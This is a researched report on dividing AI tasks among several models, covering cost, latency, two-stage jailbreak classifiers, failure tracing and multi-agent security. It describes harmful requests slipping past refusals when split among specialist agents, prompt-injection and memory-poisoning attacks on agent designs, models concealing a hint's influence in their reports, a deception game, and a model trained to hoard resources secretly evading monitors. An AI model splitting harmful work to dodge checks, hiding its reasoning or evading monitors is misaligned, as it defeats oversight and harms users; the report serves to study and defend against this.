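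Sharma and Mehta favour small models for most agent work but prefer frontier models for "safety-critical judgment under significant distribution shift", where inputs differ a good deal from those in training. Their survey includes a table in which small models with enforced formats are more reliable than a large one, but they label the values as representative and tell readers to fill in their own measurements, so the table is not evidence. They also recommend retraining specialised models every week on logged failures, after which the company has to run its tests again on each new model.

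### A small model in front of a stronger checker

Small models have a better record as filters. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger checker, which decides. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to object detection in 2001, when a first step that used little compute threw out most image regions, leaving fewer for the steps that used more.

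Anthropic uses such filters against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give answers its developer has forbidden. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, with no escalation. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared its own version of that design with three successors.

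| System | Computation | Serious vulnerabilities per million test attacks | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the first classifier uses about a third as much computation as the second and passes about 10% of traffic to it. The system reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier, but a newer second-stage model accounts for a threefold reduction by itself. The two-stage arrangement and other engineering improvements together account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

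The probe in the last system is a simple formula applied to the internal numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe escalated 5.5% of real traffic. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the best probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the larger one. Its mistakes overlapped less with the larger classifier's than the small classifier's did, so the probe and the larger classifier together caught more attacks than the two classifiers together.

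The difference between the security figures in the last two rows could easily be chance, because the last row is based on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and the row above it on five in 569,000. Experts outside the official test programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, but this took substantial effort.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card of July 2025 gives error rates for both stages of its biology monitor. A fast classifier decides whether content concerns biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether a biological answer is safe to show. The classifier had a recall (the share of relevant cases it catches) of 96.0% and a precision (the share of its flags that are correct) of 73.7%. The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on deliberately difficult examples. Multiplying the two recalls gives about 80%, which is too pessimistic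 for ordinary traffic because those examples were so hard. OpenAI chose high recall knowing that it would block some safe uses, but the card doesn't report the share of all requests wrongly refused or the added computation. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside critique, adds that sophisticated users may well evade the monitor more often than its test score suggests.

### What the escalated share determines

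If every exchange goes through the first stage and a share *e* goes on to the second, then:

average cost = first-stage cost + *e* × second-stage cost

The same formula gives the average delay. In Cunningham and colleagues' third system, the first stage has a third of the second's cost, and 10% of inputs are escalated. By the formula, the first stage should account for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total, which matches the figure they report.

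An invented case shows what else changes with *e*. A service handles 100,000 exchanges, of which 20 are harmful. The small classifier costs $0.20 per 1,000 exchanges and takes 0.3 seconds, while the strong checker costs $5 per 1,000 and takes 4 seconds. The strong checker catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones. The small classifier passes 85%, 95% or 99% of the harmful exchanges to the strong checker, depending on how many exchanges it escalates overall.

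| Share escalated | Cost per 1,000 | Average delay | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.30 | 0.4 seconds | 77% | 20 |
| 5% | $0.45 | 0.5 seconds | 86% | 50 |
| 20% | $1.20 | 1.1 seconds | 89% | 200 |
| Strong checker alone | $5.00 | 4.0 seconds | 90% | 1,000 |

Escalating 5% of exchanges to the strong checker costs less than a tenth as much as using it on all of them, and catches nearly as many harmful ones. If the small classifier refused requests itself instead of escalating them, about 5,000 harmless exchanges would be refused instead of 50. The table probably understates wrong refusals, because the harmless exchanges that reach the strong checker are the ones that look most suspicious. The average delay is also a little misleading, since most users wait 0.3 seconds and the rest wait 4.3 seconds.

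### What a weak checker misses

The second stage can't correct an exchange that the first stage never passes on. This matters little when the first stage has an easy question to answer, such as "is this about biology?", which is much easier than answering a question about biology. Subtle faults are a bigger problem because they look normal to a weak model. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment with Hoodwinked, a game in which one player secretly kills others and has to persuade the rest that it is innocent. As the killer, GPT-4 avoided being caught more often than smaller models did, and larger models deceived smaller ones.

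In the contract example, a small model could check that a finding cites the right clause. But if a frontier model writes a fluent memo that misjudges how an indemnity interacts with a liability cap, the small model may miss the error. A probe avoids part of this problem because it reads the frontier model's internal activations, but a company that buys access to a commercial model usually can't see them.

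Sending a random sample of unflagged work to the strong checker helps find common faults but hardly helps with rare ones. If 2% of contract findings are wrong, a sample of a few hundred will show the problem. In the invented service, however, escalating 5% of exchanges leaves one harmful exchange among the other 95,000, and a random 1% sample of those has a 1% chance of including it. The operator can measure how often a filter misses faults that rare only by planting known examples and counting how many get through.

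## Overseeing each step and overseeing the whole task

A split system produces a written result at each step, and an overseer (a person or a program) can examine it before the next step uses it. The contract system produces a plan, twelve briefs, twelve sets of findings and a memo. A lawyer who doubts a sentence in the memo can look up the finding behind it, compare that finding with the section the worker read, and rerun only that worker. The single-model version produces only its notes besides the memo, and the memo may not depend on them.

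### Finding the step that failed

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing a fault to one component, calls for a record of every step's input and output and of the agent that acted. Reports alone aren't enough, because a worker's report often doesn't show what its brief left out. In Santos's tax pilot, only the worker's input would have shown that line items were missing.

Tracing a failure to its source is difficult even with good records. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled the agent and step responsible. Their best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. Identifying the agent is easier because an agent may take many steps, and blaming any of them still points to the right agent. In the contract system each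 worker acts once, so finding the right worker also finds the right step.

People can also disagree about which step is to blame. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest error that led to the failure. In the contract example, that is the plan that separated clauses 3 and 41. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. By that standard, the plan may not be to blame, because the worker with clause 41 could still have reported that a definition was missing.

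### Supervising the process

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) makes the best-known case for building AI systems out of steps that people can check. Under outcome supervision, developers adjust all the parts of a system until its final results score well. Under process supervision, they divide the task into steps that people understand, and judge each step on its own merits. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, and summarise those that were. A person can check each step without knowing whether the supplements work.

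Ought gives two reasons to prefer overseeing each step. The first is that for some tasks, such as forecasting over decades, results arrive too late or cost too much to learn from. The second is that a capable system trained to score well on a measure of success may learn to manipulate the measure. That risk is smaller if developers understand what each part of the system is for and judge it on how well it does that job.

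The same essay concedes that end-to-end training, which tunes all the parts together for one final score, can almost always improve that score. But this training makes the parts lose their separate meanings. MuZero, a system that plays Go and chess, has three networks that were trained jointly, so the one that looks like a model of how the game unfolds need not represent anything a person would recognise. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced earlier structured ones.

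Today's split systems often combine the two approaches. ToolOrchestra's coordinator exchanges readable messages with its workers, but its training reward did not depend on whether its stated reasoning was sound.

### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Reading the steps is useful only if they reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers call written reasoning that does so "faithful". Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question makes the reasoning more faithful. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to one Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and compared three methods:

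- **Step by step.** The model writes out its reasoning and then answers.
- **Subquestions in one context.** The model writes and answers subquestions one at a time, with the original question in view.
- **Subquestions in separate contexts.** The model lists subquestions and answers each in a fresh context that doesn't contain the original question. A final call receives the original question and all the answers.

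One example is the question of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With separate contexts, one call returns the year The Shins formed, another returns the year Paramore formed, and only the final call compares the two.

To test faithfulness, the researchers cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to reach its usual answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed. In another test, they added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

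| Measure | Step by step | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with step-by-step reasoning, but accuracy was still higher than when the model answered without any reasoning (79.7%). With separate contexts, the model also needed more of its reasoning to reach its usual answer.

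The table suggests that writing subquestions accounts for most of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes, since the increase occurs even in one context. It also suggests that resistance to the user's suggestion comes from using separate contexts, because subquestions in one context made the model easier to sway. The suggestion still has some influence with separate contexts, probably because the final call includes it. In another test, every example in the prompt had "A" as its correct answer, and this bias made little difference to any of the three methods.

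Greater sensitivity to mistakes is an advantage only if somebody checks the steps. A false intermediate result does more damage when the answer depends on it, as Santos also found with false tax records. The measure is also indirect. A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it keeps its original answer, so its reasoning gets a lower faithfulness score. Radhakrishnan and colleagues could not observe the model's real reasoning, and they don't claim that their results hold for other models or tasks.

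### What reasoning models leave out of their reports

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 such models 498 questions with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained only 7% of the variation, so choosing smaller or larger workers would not reliably raise this rate.

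By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. In a split system, a worker usually hands over only its answer, so an operator who stores only the handoffs may lose the best evidence of what influenced the worker.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study that Young cites found 39%. The difference is partly because Young's hints were more explicit. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, in which case such tests overstate the problem. But *RFEval* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, and that a correct answer doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning. Young gave the models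 each question whole, so the results don't show whether separate contexts still help with reasoning models.

### When no worker sees the purpose

A worker model that sees only its own subquestion is harder to bias, but it can't tell what its answer will be used for. Most steps in a fraud are ordinary office work, and a model that would refuse the whole request may carry out each of them when asked separately.

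Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, measured this with harmful requests from three existing benchmarks: 100 tasks in a web browser, 160 in code writing and 44 on a desktop computer. They tested 13 arrangements that differed in how the agents divided the work, how they communicated and what they could see of each other's records. They recorded whether the system refused each request during planning, refused it after delegation, took a harmful action without finishing, or completed the task. They also ran harmless tasks. None of the prompts contained safety instructions, so every refusal came from the model's training.

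The table shows the browser results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. "Specialists" are workers limited to certain actions, such as clicking or scrolling.

| Arrangement | Refused in planning | Refused after delegation | Harmful action, task unfinished | Harmful task completed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% | 92.9% |
| Coordinator, one worker given a detailed plan | 90% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 92.9% |
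| Coordinator directing one worker action by action | 82% | 4% | 11% | 3% | 92.9% |
| Coordinator, two specialists | 40% | 2% | 20% | 38% | 95.2% |
| Coordinator, four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% | 97.6% |
| Four specialists who delegate to each other (mesh) | 78% | 4% | 11% | 7% | 81.0% |

Dividing the work between two specialists almost quadrupled the share of harmful tasks completed, relative to a single agent. Three other arrangements completed 7%, 5% and 3% of the harmful tasks, against 10% for the single agent, but with 100 tasks the differences between these four figures could be chance. The best choice also depends on whether harm means completing a harmful task or taking any harmful action. Directing each action led to the fewest completed harmful tasks, but the system took at least one harmful action in 14% of cases, compared with 7% when one worker received a detailed plan.

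The danger does not show up in the results for harmless tasks. Hagag and colleagues describe the system with specialists as both more capable and more vulnerable, but the evidence for greater capability is weak because the two specialists completed only one more of the 42 harmless tasks than the single agent did.

The researchers attribute this to each specialist receiving a narrow instruction without the original request, and to the coordinator dividing the task without assessing whether it is safe. The narrow instructions explain why so few specialists refused, but not why the coordinator refused 82% of requests when it directed one worker action by action and only 40% when it had two specialists. The coordinator saw the whole request both times. Its role or prompt probably matters as well, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

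### Results for other tasks and models

The pattern changed in the other two environments. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 each completed. In the chain, each specialist passes its result to the next in a fixed order.

| Arrangement | Code, GPT-4o | Code, GPT-5.4 | Desktop, GPT-4o | Desktop, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 9.4% | 0% | 4.5% | 11.4% |
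| Coordinator, one worker given a detailed plan | 23.1% | 0% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| Coordinator directing one worker action by action | 25.0% | 0% | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| Coordinator, two specialists | 25.6% | 0% | 4.5% | 11.4% |
| Coordinator, four specialists | 17.5% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Chain of four specialists | 42.5% | 1.2% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 20.6% | 0% | 13.6% | 6.8% |

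With GPT-4o, every way of splitting the coding tasks increased the harm, including action-by-action supervision, which had looked safest on browser tasks. The chain, which ran from design through coding and review to testing, was the worst. It refused only 8.1% of requests during planning, possibly because a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later workers.

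GPT-5.4 refused almost all the coding requests no matter how the work was divided. In the browser, it never completed more than 3% of harmful tasks. But when a worker carried out a detailed plan, the system took at least one harmful action in 28% of cases, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4 working alone.

On the desktop, using four specialists cut the share of harmful tasks GPT-5.4 completed from 11.4% to 6.8%, a difference of two tasks out of 44. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 42% to 22%, so the specialists may have completed fewer harmful tasks only because they were worse at using the computer.

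Results for other models in the browser test varied widely. Moving from one agent to two specialists raised the rate of harmful completions from 1% to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B. Hagag and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of each model's safety training.

All the agents in a given arrangement ran on the same base model, so the experiment tests the effect of dividing a task but can't show what happens when a frontier model directs small models. It also covers only malicious users, not prompt injection, and no arrangement included a separate safety monitor.

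### Differences between agent designs

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared eight agent designs, all running on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It tested 14 kinds of attack on research tasks and counted a security break when, for example, an agent used a tool without permission or replaced its goal with an attacker's. The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph, which has a structured control flow, to 51% for AutoGPT.

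The researchers also switched features off one at a time on two of the designs. Removing lasting memory reduced successful attacks using poisoned search material and manipulated plans by up to 35%. Removing retries made the agents much less vulnerable to attacks that run up the victim's bill, so an operator who relies on retries to correct errors should cap them.

Puppala and colleagues don't claim to rank the products, because the designs also differed in their tools and retry limits. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. The results need caution, too, because the paper is inconsistent about direct prompt injection. It labels all eight designs as exposed to that attack, which by its definition requires a break rate of at least 30%, but it reports an average below 20%.

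### Restoring the view of the whole

The simplest remedy is to have a model judge the full request before the coordinator divides it. If GPT-4o did this and refused as often as it did during planning when working alone, it would stop 75 of the 100 harmful browser requests. The two specialists could then complete at most 25% of the requests, down from 38%. This limit is a calculation, not a test result. Checking requests one at a time also can't detect a harmful purpose that only becomes clear over several.

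Another remedy is to tell each worker what its step is for. The browser test gave this some support, since agents in the mesh could see the goal and completed fewer harmful tasks than the specialists under a coordinator. But the mesh was worse than a single agent with GPT-4o on both code and desktop tasks. Giving specialists the full history of every agent's actions and reasoning didn't reliably help. With four specialists under a coordinator, it raised harmful completions from 31% to 33% in the browser and from 17.5% to 23.8% in code.

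Telling workers the purpose also conflicts with the information barriers described earlier:

- **Privacy.** The purpose of a request may be one of the details that a system like PAPILLON should keep from an outside model.
- **Bias.** Separate contexts made reasoning more faithful because the subquestions left out the user's suggestion. Copying the original request into every brief would put it back.
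- **Prompt injection.** If the user has pasted untrusted text into the request, copying the request spreads any hidden instructions to every worker.

A short statement of purpose reduces these conflicts, but the coordinator may describe a harmful task in harmless terms if it writes the statement. Software could instead choose a label from a fixed list, such as "contract review", although a broad label may give a worker too little information to justify a refusal.

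A separate reviewer can see the whole task without removing the barriers between workers. It reads the request, the plan and the workers' results, has no tools, and can return only "continue" or "stop". Hostile text in that material might still cause it to approve a task wrongly, but could do nothing more. The reviewer has to run before any step that is hard to undo. In the browser test with two specialists, 20% of harmful requests led to a harmful action even though the system never finished the task. A review of the finished result would come too late to prevent those actions.

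In the contract example, a frontier reviewer would read about 8,600 tokens and write a 100-token verdict. At the prices and speeds used earlier, this adds 1.8 cents and 2.6 seconds. The reviewer could notice that the memo serves a purpose the company would not approve, but it would miss the link between clauses 3 and 41 unless a worker had reported it. To find the link on its own, the reviewer would have to read the contract, which would add another 12 cents and make the split system more expensive than the frontier model alone.

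## When splitting a task pays off

In the contract example, the frontier model alone costs $0.15 and takes 44 seconds. The split version, with twelve small workers in parallel, costs $0.042 and takes 28 seconds. These figures leave out the cost of wrong memos, which the company doesn't always notice, and of maintaining fourteen calls instead of one. Splitting saves money overall only if those costs average less than the 11-cent difference per contract.

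### When failed attempts go back to the frontier model

Suppose the company detects every bad memo from the split version and then gives the whole contract to the frontier model. This fallback means paying for both attempts. If the split version fails with probability *r*:

average cost = split cost + *r* × single-model cost

Splitting saves money while this average stays below the single-model cost, so the condition is:

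*r* < 1 − (split cost / single-model cost)

The same rule works for time. In both cases, the highest acceptable failure rate equals the share that splitting saves when nothing fails.

| Arrangement | Saves money up to a failure rate of | Saves time up to a failure rate of |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in parallel | 72% | 37% |
| The same, plus a frontier reviewer of the plan and findings | 60% | 31% |
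| Workers one after another | 72% | never saves time |

If each worker is right 98% of the time, 22% of contracts get at least one wrong finding. If the system detected every error and used a fallback, the average contract would cost 7.5 cents and take 37 seconds, both less than with the frontier model alone. But the contracts with errors would take 72 seconds. If the user needs the memo within a minute, the split system would miss the deadline on those contracts, while the frontier model would always meet it.

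The rule also depends on the second attempt succeeding. Different models often make the same mistakes, so the frontier model is more likely to fail on a contract that the small workers failed on than on an average contract.

### Errors that nobody notices

A fallback can't help with an error that nobody detects. Splitting pays only if:

saving per task > extra undetected errors per task × damage per error

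The saving in the example is 10.76 cents per contract. If an undetected error costs the company $50, one extra error in about 465 contracts cancels the saving.

| Damage from one undetected error | Saving disappears at one extra error in |
|---|---|
| $5 | 46 contracts |
| $50 | 465 contracts |
| $1,000 | 9,300 contracts |
| $100,000 | 930,000 contracts |

Differences this small are expensive to measure. To be 95% confident that the split version makes such an error in fewer than one contract in 465, the company would need to check about 1,400 memos and find none. At ten minutes per memo, that would take a lawyer over 230 hours, while splitting saves $150 on those 1,400 contracts. Splitting could also reduce errors, and one fewer $50 error per 465 contracts would double its advantage.

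Waiting time may matter more than either model's price. If a lawyer whose time costs $60 an hour waits for the memo, the 16 seconds saved are worth 27 cents, more than twice the saving on model calls. If the workers run one after another, the extra 19 seconds cost over 30 cents and outweigh the saving on model calls. These gains and losses disappear if the lawyer does something else in the meantime.

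### Trying a small model first

An operator can also use a fallback without dividing the task. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a small model tries the whole task under a time limit, and a large model starts from scratch if the small one fails. The study used two open models from the same family, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.7 (355 billion), on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

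| Difficulty (time an engineer would need) | Share of tasks | Solved by small model | Solved by large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| Over 1 hour | 9% | 2% | 36% |

The researchers ran each model alone, then used the records of 466 tasks to calculate what the combined system would have done. With the small model limited to two hours, computation would have fallen by 16.4%, from 2,585 GPU-hours to 2,160. It would have fallen by 33.5% on the easy tasks, which implies a reduction of about 8.5% on the rest.

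The average time per task doubled, from 41.6 minutes to 84.5. Cutting the time limit from two hours to 30 minutes reduced this to 65.5. These figures imply that, with the two-hour limit, the small model spent at least 43 minutes on the average task, longer than the large model took alone. The small model was cheaper because it occupied fewer GPUs. As in the contract example, a system with a fallback can save money even if its first attempt often fails, but it soon stops saving time as failures increase.

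The combined system solved 73.4% of tasks, compared with 71.2% for the large model alone. This probably overstates how well the combined system would do in practice, because the simulation used the benchmark's own tests to decide when the small model had failed. A company fixing a newly reported bug would have to rely on its own tests, which would accept some wrong patches, and those tasks would never be sent to the large model.

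Zhou and colleagues also simulated a router that was given each task's difficulty in advance and sent the hard ones straight to the large model. It saved 17.9%, only 1.5 percentage points more than trying the small model first, so they see little reason to train a router for this kind of work. They warn that the result depends on the mix of tasks, since 91% of these were easy or medium. It also depends on the choice of small model. They decided against Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which solved more tasks, because it took many more steps and so cost more per task.

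### How many tasks it takes to cover the upkeep

Somebody has to build the split system, watch it and update it, and this costs much the same whether it handles ten tasks a day or ten thousand. Delegation Risk Framework's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* includes these costs in a break-even calculation. The site advocates splitting and its figures have no independent review, but its method is explicit enough to check:

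monthly gain = model savings + reduction in expected damage − upkeep

months to break even = initial investment / monthly gain

The site estimates that splitting a task adds $10,000 to $18,000 in initial work and about $2,000 a month in upkeep. Expected damage, which the Delegation Risk Framework calls delegation risk, is the sum of each possible harm's probability times its cost. For example, cutting the monthly chance of a $50,000 data leak from 0.5% to 0.1% reduces expected damage by $200 a month. The probabilities are the site's estimates, and its experiments didn't measure them.

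The site also publishes break-even times for four uses, but most of these times contradict its own formula. The fifth column below shows the times the formula gives for the site's inputs.

| Use | Tasks per month | Model savings | Damage avoided | Break-even by the formula | Break-even in the site's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tool | 1,000 | $90 | $100 | never | 5–8 months |
| Autonomous agent | 10,000 | $900 | $2,000 | 11–20 months | 3–4 months |
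| Customer-facing product | 50,000 | $4,600 | $500 | 3–6 months | 2–3 months |
| High-volume service | 500,000 | $46,000 | $800 | under 1 month | under 1 month |

The internal tool gains $190 a month and costs $2,000 to maintain, so the company loses $1,810 every month and never recovers its investment.

The model savings are doubtful too. The cost-benefit page estimates that splitting cuts model costs by 82%, from $120 to $21 per 1,000 tasks, assuming narrow models replace GPT-4 for most of the work. But Delegation Risk Framework's *Empirical Tests and Validation* reports an experiment on summarising research in which splitting raised the model cost by half, from $0.12 to $0.18 per task, and to $0.22 with checks included. If each task costs 6 cents more instead of 9 cents less, none of the four uses ever breaks even. Both pages give a median latency of 4.1 seconds for the split system and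 2.3 seconds for the single agent.

The safety results come from benchmarks that the site itself calls synthetic. Human testers made 100 attempts to get harmful output from each system or to bypass its safeguards. They succeeded 34 times against a single GPT-4 agent and 12 times against a system with three components. Adding guardrails to the single agent reduced the number to 21, and adding checks to the split system reduced it to 9. For a company with an existing agent, the fairest comparison is between the single agent with guardrails (21) and the split system without added checks (12), but with 100 attempts each, chance could explain that gap. In experiments by Hagag and colleagues, however, splitting browser tasks among specialists made GPT-4o complete more harmful requests.

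In another of the site's experiments, testers trained a model to secretly accumulate resources. Monitors detected it in 3 of 10 trials when it worked as a single agent and in 9 of 10 when it worked in a split system. Ten trials of each setup on an artificial case are too few to estimate the value of better detection.

If the contract system also costs $2,000 a month to maintain, the company needs about 18,600 contracts a month to cover the upkeep. That rises to about 27,000 if 22% of contracts go back to the frontier model. Few companies receive that many contracts, though an insurer might process that many claims.

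### Which tasks gain from a team

The contract calculation takes the quality of the split version as given. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how dividing the work changes quality. The researchers, from Google and MIT, ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools and prompts the same and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

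- independent agents, whose outputs the software joins together without comparing them
- a coordinator that directs three workers over as many as five rounds
- three agents that debate their answers for three rounds
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and workers that can also message each other

The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for two of the teams. For example, +81% on financial analysis means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

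| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

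Debating agents did better than the other teams on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Their scores rose 75% on financial analysis and fell 42% on the PlanCraft benchmark. Averaged over all benchmarks and teams, the change was close to zero.

Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. For a question about a merger, one worker can read the news and regulatory announcements, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. None needs to wait for the others, while a single agent works through the same sources in turn and covers less. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three moves: it looked up the recipe, placed the six blocks and crafted the item. The coordinated team assigned one worker to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third worker did anything necessary.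 Kim, Gu and colleagues rate the two benchmarks as almost equally complex, so the difference seems to come from whether the steps depend on each other.

They also report that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, extra agents tend to bring no further gain. This is plausible because a strong baseline leaves fewer failures to correct, while the coordination overhead stays the same. On the software repair and command-line benchmarks, the rule fitted 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs.

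The statistical support for the ceiling is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, so the researchers repeated their analysis with a method that accounts for this. They still found that teams do well on tasks that a single agent also does well. But the ceiling effect, in which adding agents helps less as the single agent improves, was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105). The 45% figure also depends on an estimated effect of team size that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the command-line tasks, a coordinator made the results worse even though the average single agent was well below the ceiling.

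The formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back from the analysis. It did worse on web research with three newer models, wrongly predicting for each one that the hybrid team would be best. Operators would learn more from running a single agent on a few dozen of their own tasks than from applying the formula.

### How errors spread in each kind of team

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error factor |
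|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. The error factor estimates, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work the failures between agents caused. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4% for the single agent, or about 1.2 times as often, so their error factor of 17 doesn't mean they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. In the statistical model, the error factor had no significant effect of its own on success.

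The order of the teams still makes sense, because a coordinator reads the agents' reports and can reject or reconcile them, while software that only joins the outputs passes an agent's mistake straight into the result. Single agents left out necessary context in 16% to 25% of cases, independent agents in 24%, debating agents in 11% and coordinated teams in 8%. Coordinated teams also contradicted themselves less often. The hybrid's agents misread each other's messages or lost track of who was doing what in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the coordinated team.

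The contract system works like a coordinated team that stops after one round. The call that writes the memo can detect that two findings conflict, but it can't send a worker back to read clause 3.

Larger teams need disproportionately more turns. For a team of *n* agents, the researchers fitted this curve:

turns ≈ 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, although the data behind it come mostly from teams of three. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five under a coordinator. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams building web applications use the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents. But the company pays for total tokens, which keep rising as the team grows, so a team of eight isn't necessarily the cheapest.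 The twelve contract workers avoid most of this growth because each writes a single report and none talks to another.

### Small workers under a strong coordinator

Most of the teams in the study used one model throughout. Kim, Gu and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web research benchmark, which is closer to what advocates of splitting recommend.

| Coordinator | Workers | Correct | Compared with an all-strong team |
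|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 19% | −15 points |
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5 | 21% | −13 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37% | −6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | −1 point |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | −19 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | −14 points |

Every mixed team did worse than a team of strong models, and weak workers hurt performance more than a weak coordinator did. The size of the effect for Claude is uncertain because the paper gives the all-strong team's score as 32% in one place and 43% in another.

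In Delegent, by contrast, even a 2-billion-parameter worker did not reduce the number of tasks solved, probably because the frontier model wrote the final code. In web research, the workers choose what to search for and read, and a coordinator that sees only their reports can't recover a page they never opened. Similarly, the memo call can't recover a conflict that a contract worker overlooked.

The study has other limits. Each of the two coding benchmarks contributed only 20 tasks. The study describes the token budgets as equal but also reports that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, so extra computation may have contributed to the gains. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models will do more tasks well without a team.

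### What companies do in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 53 systems whose builders answered a question about waiting time, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. In 15 of the 20 interviewed cases, the agent could work in the background, sometimes in hourly or overnight batches. One of these agents prepares insurance approvals for clinicians. The teams compared their agents with people doing the same work, and an agent that took a few minutes was about ten times as fast.

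Five of the 20 cases needed an immediate response, including voice agents that have to keep up with a conversation. An extra second or two from a handoff can rule out splitting for such products. The doubled running time of a timeout cascade could be acceptable in the other 15 cases.

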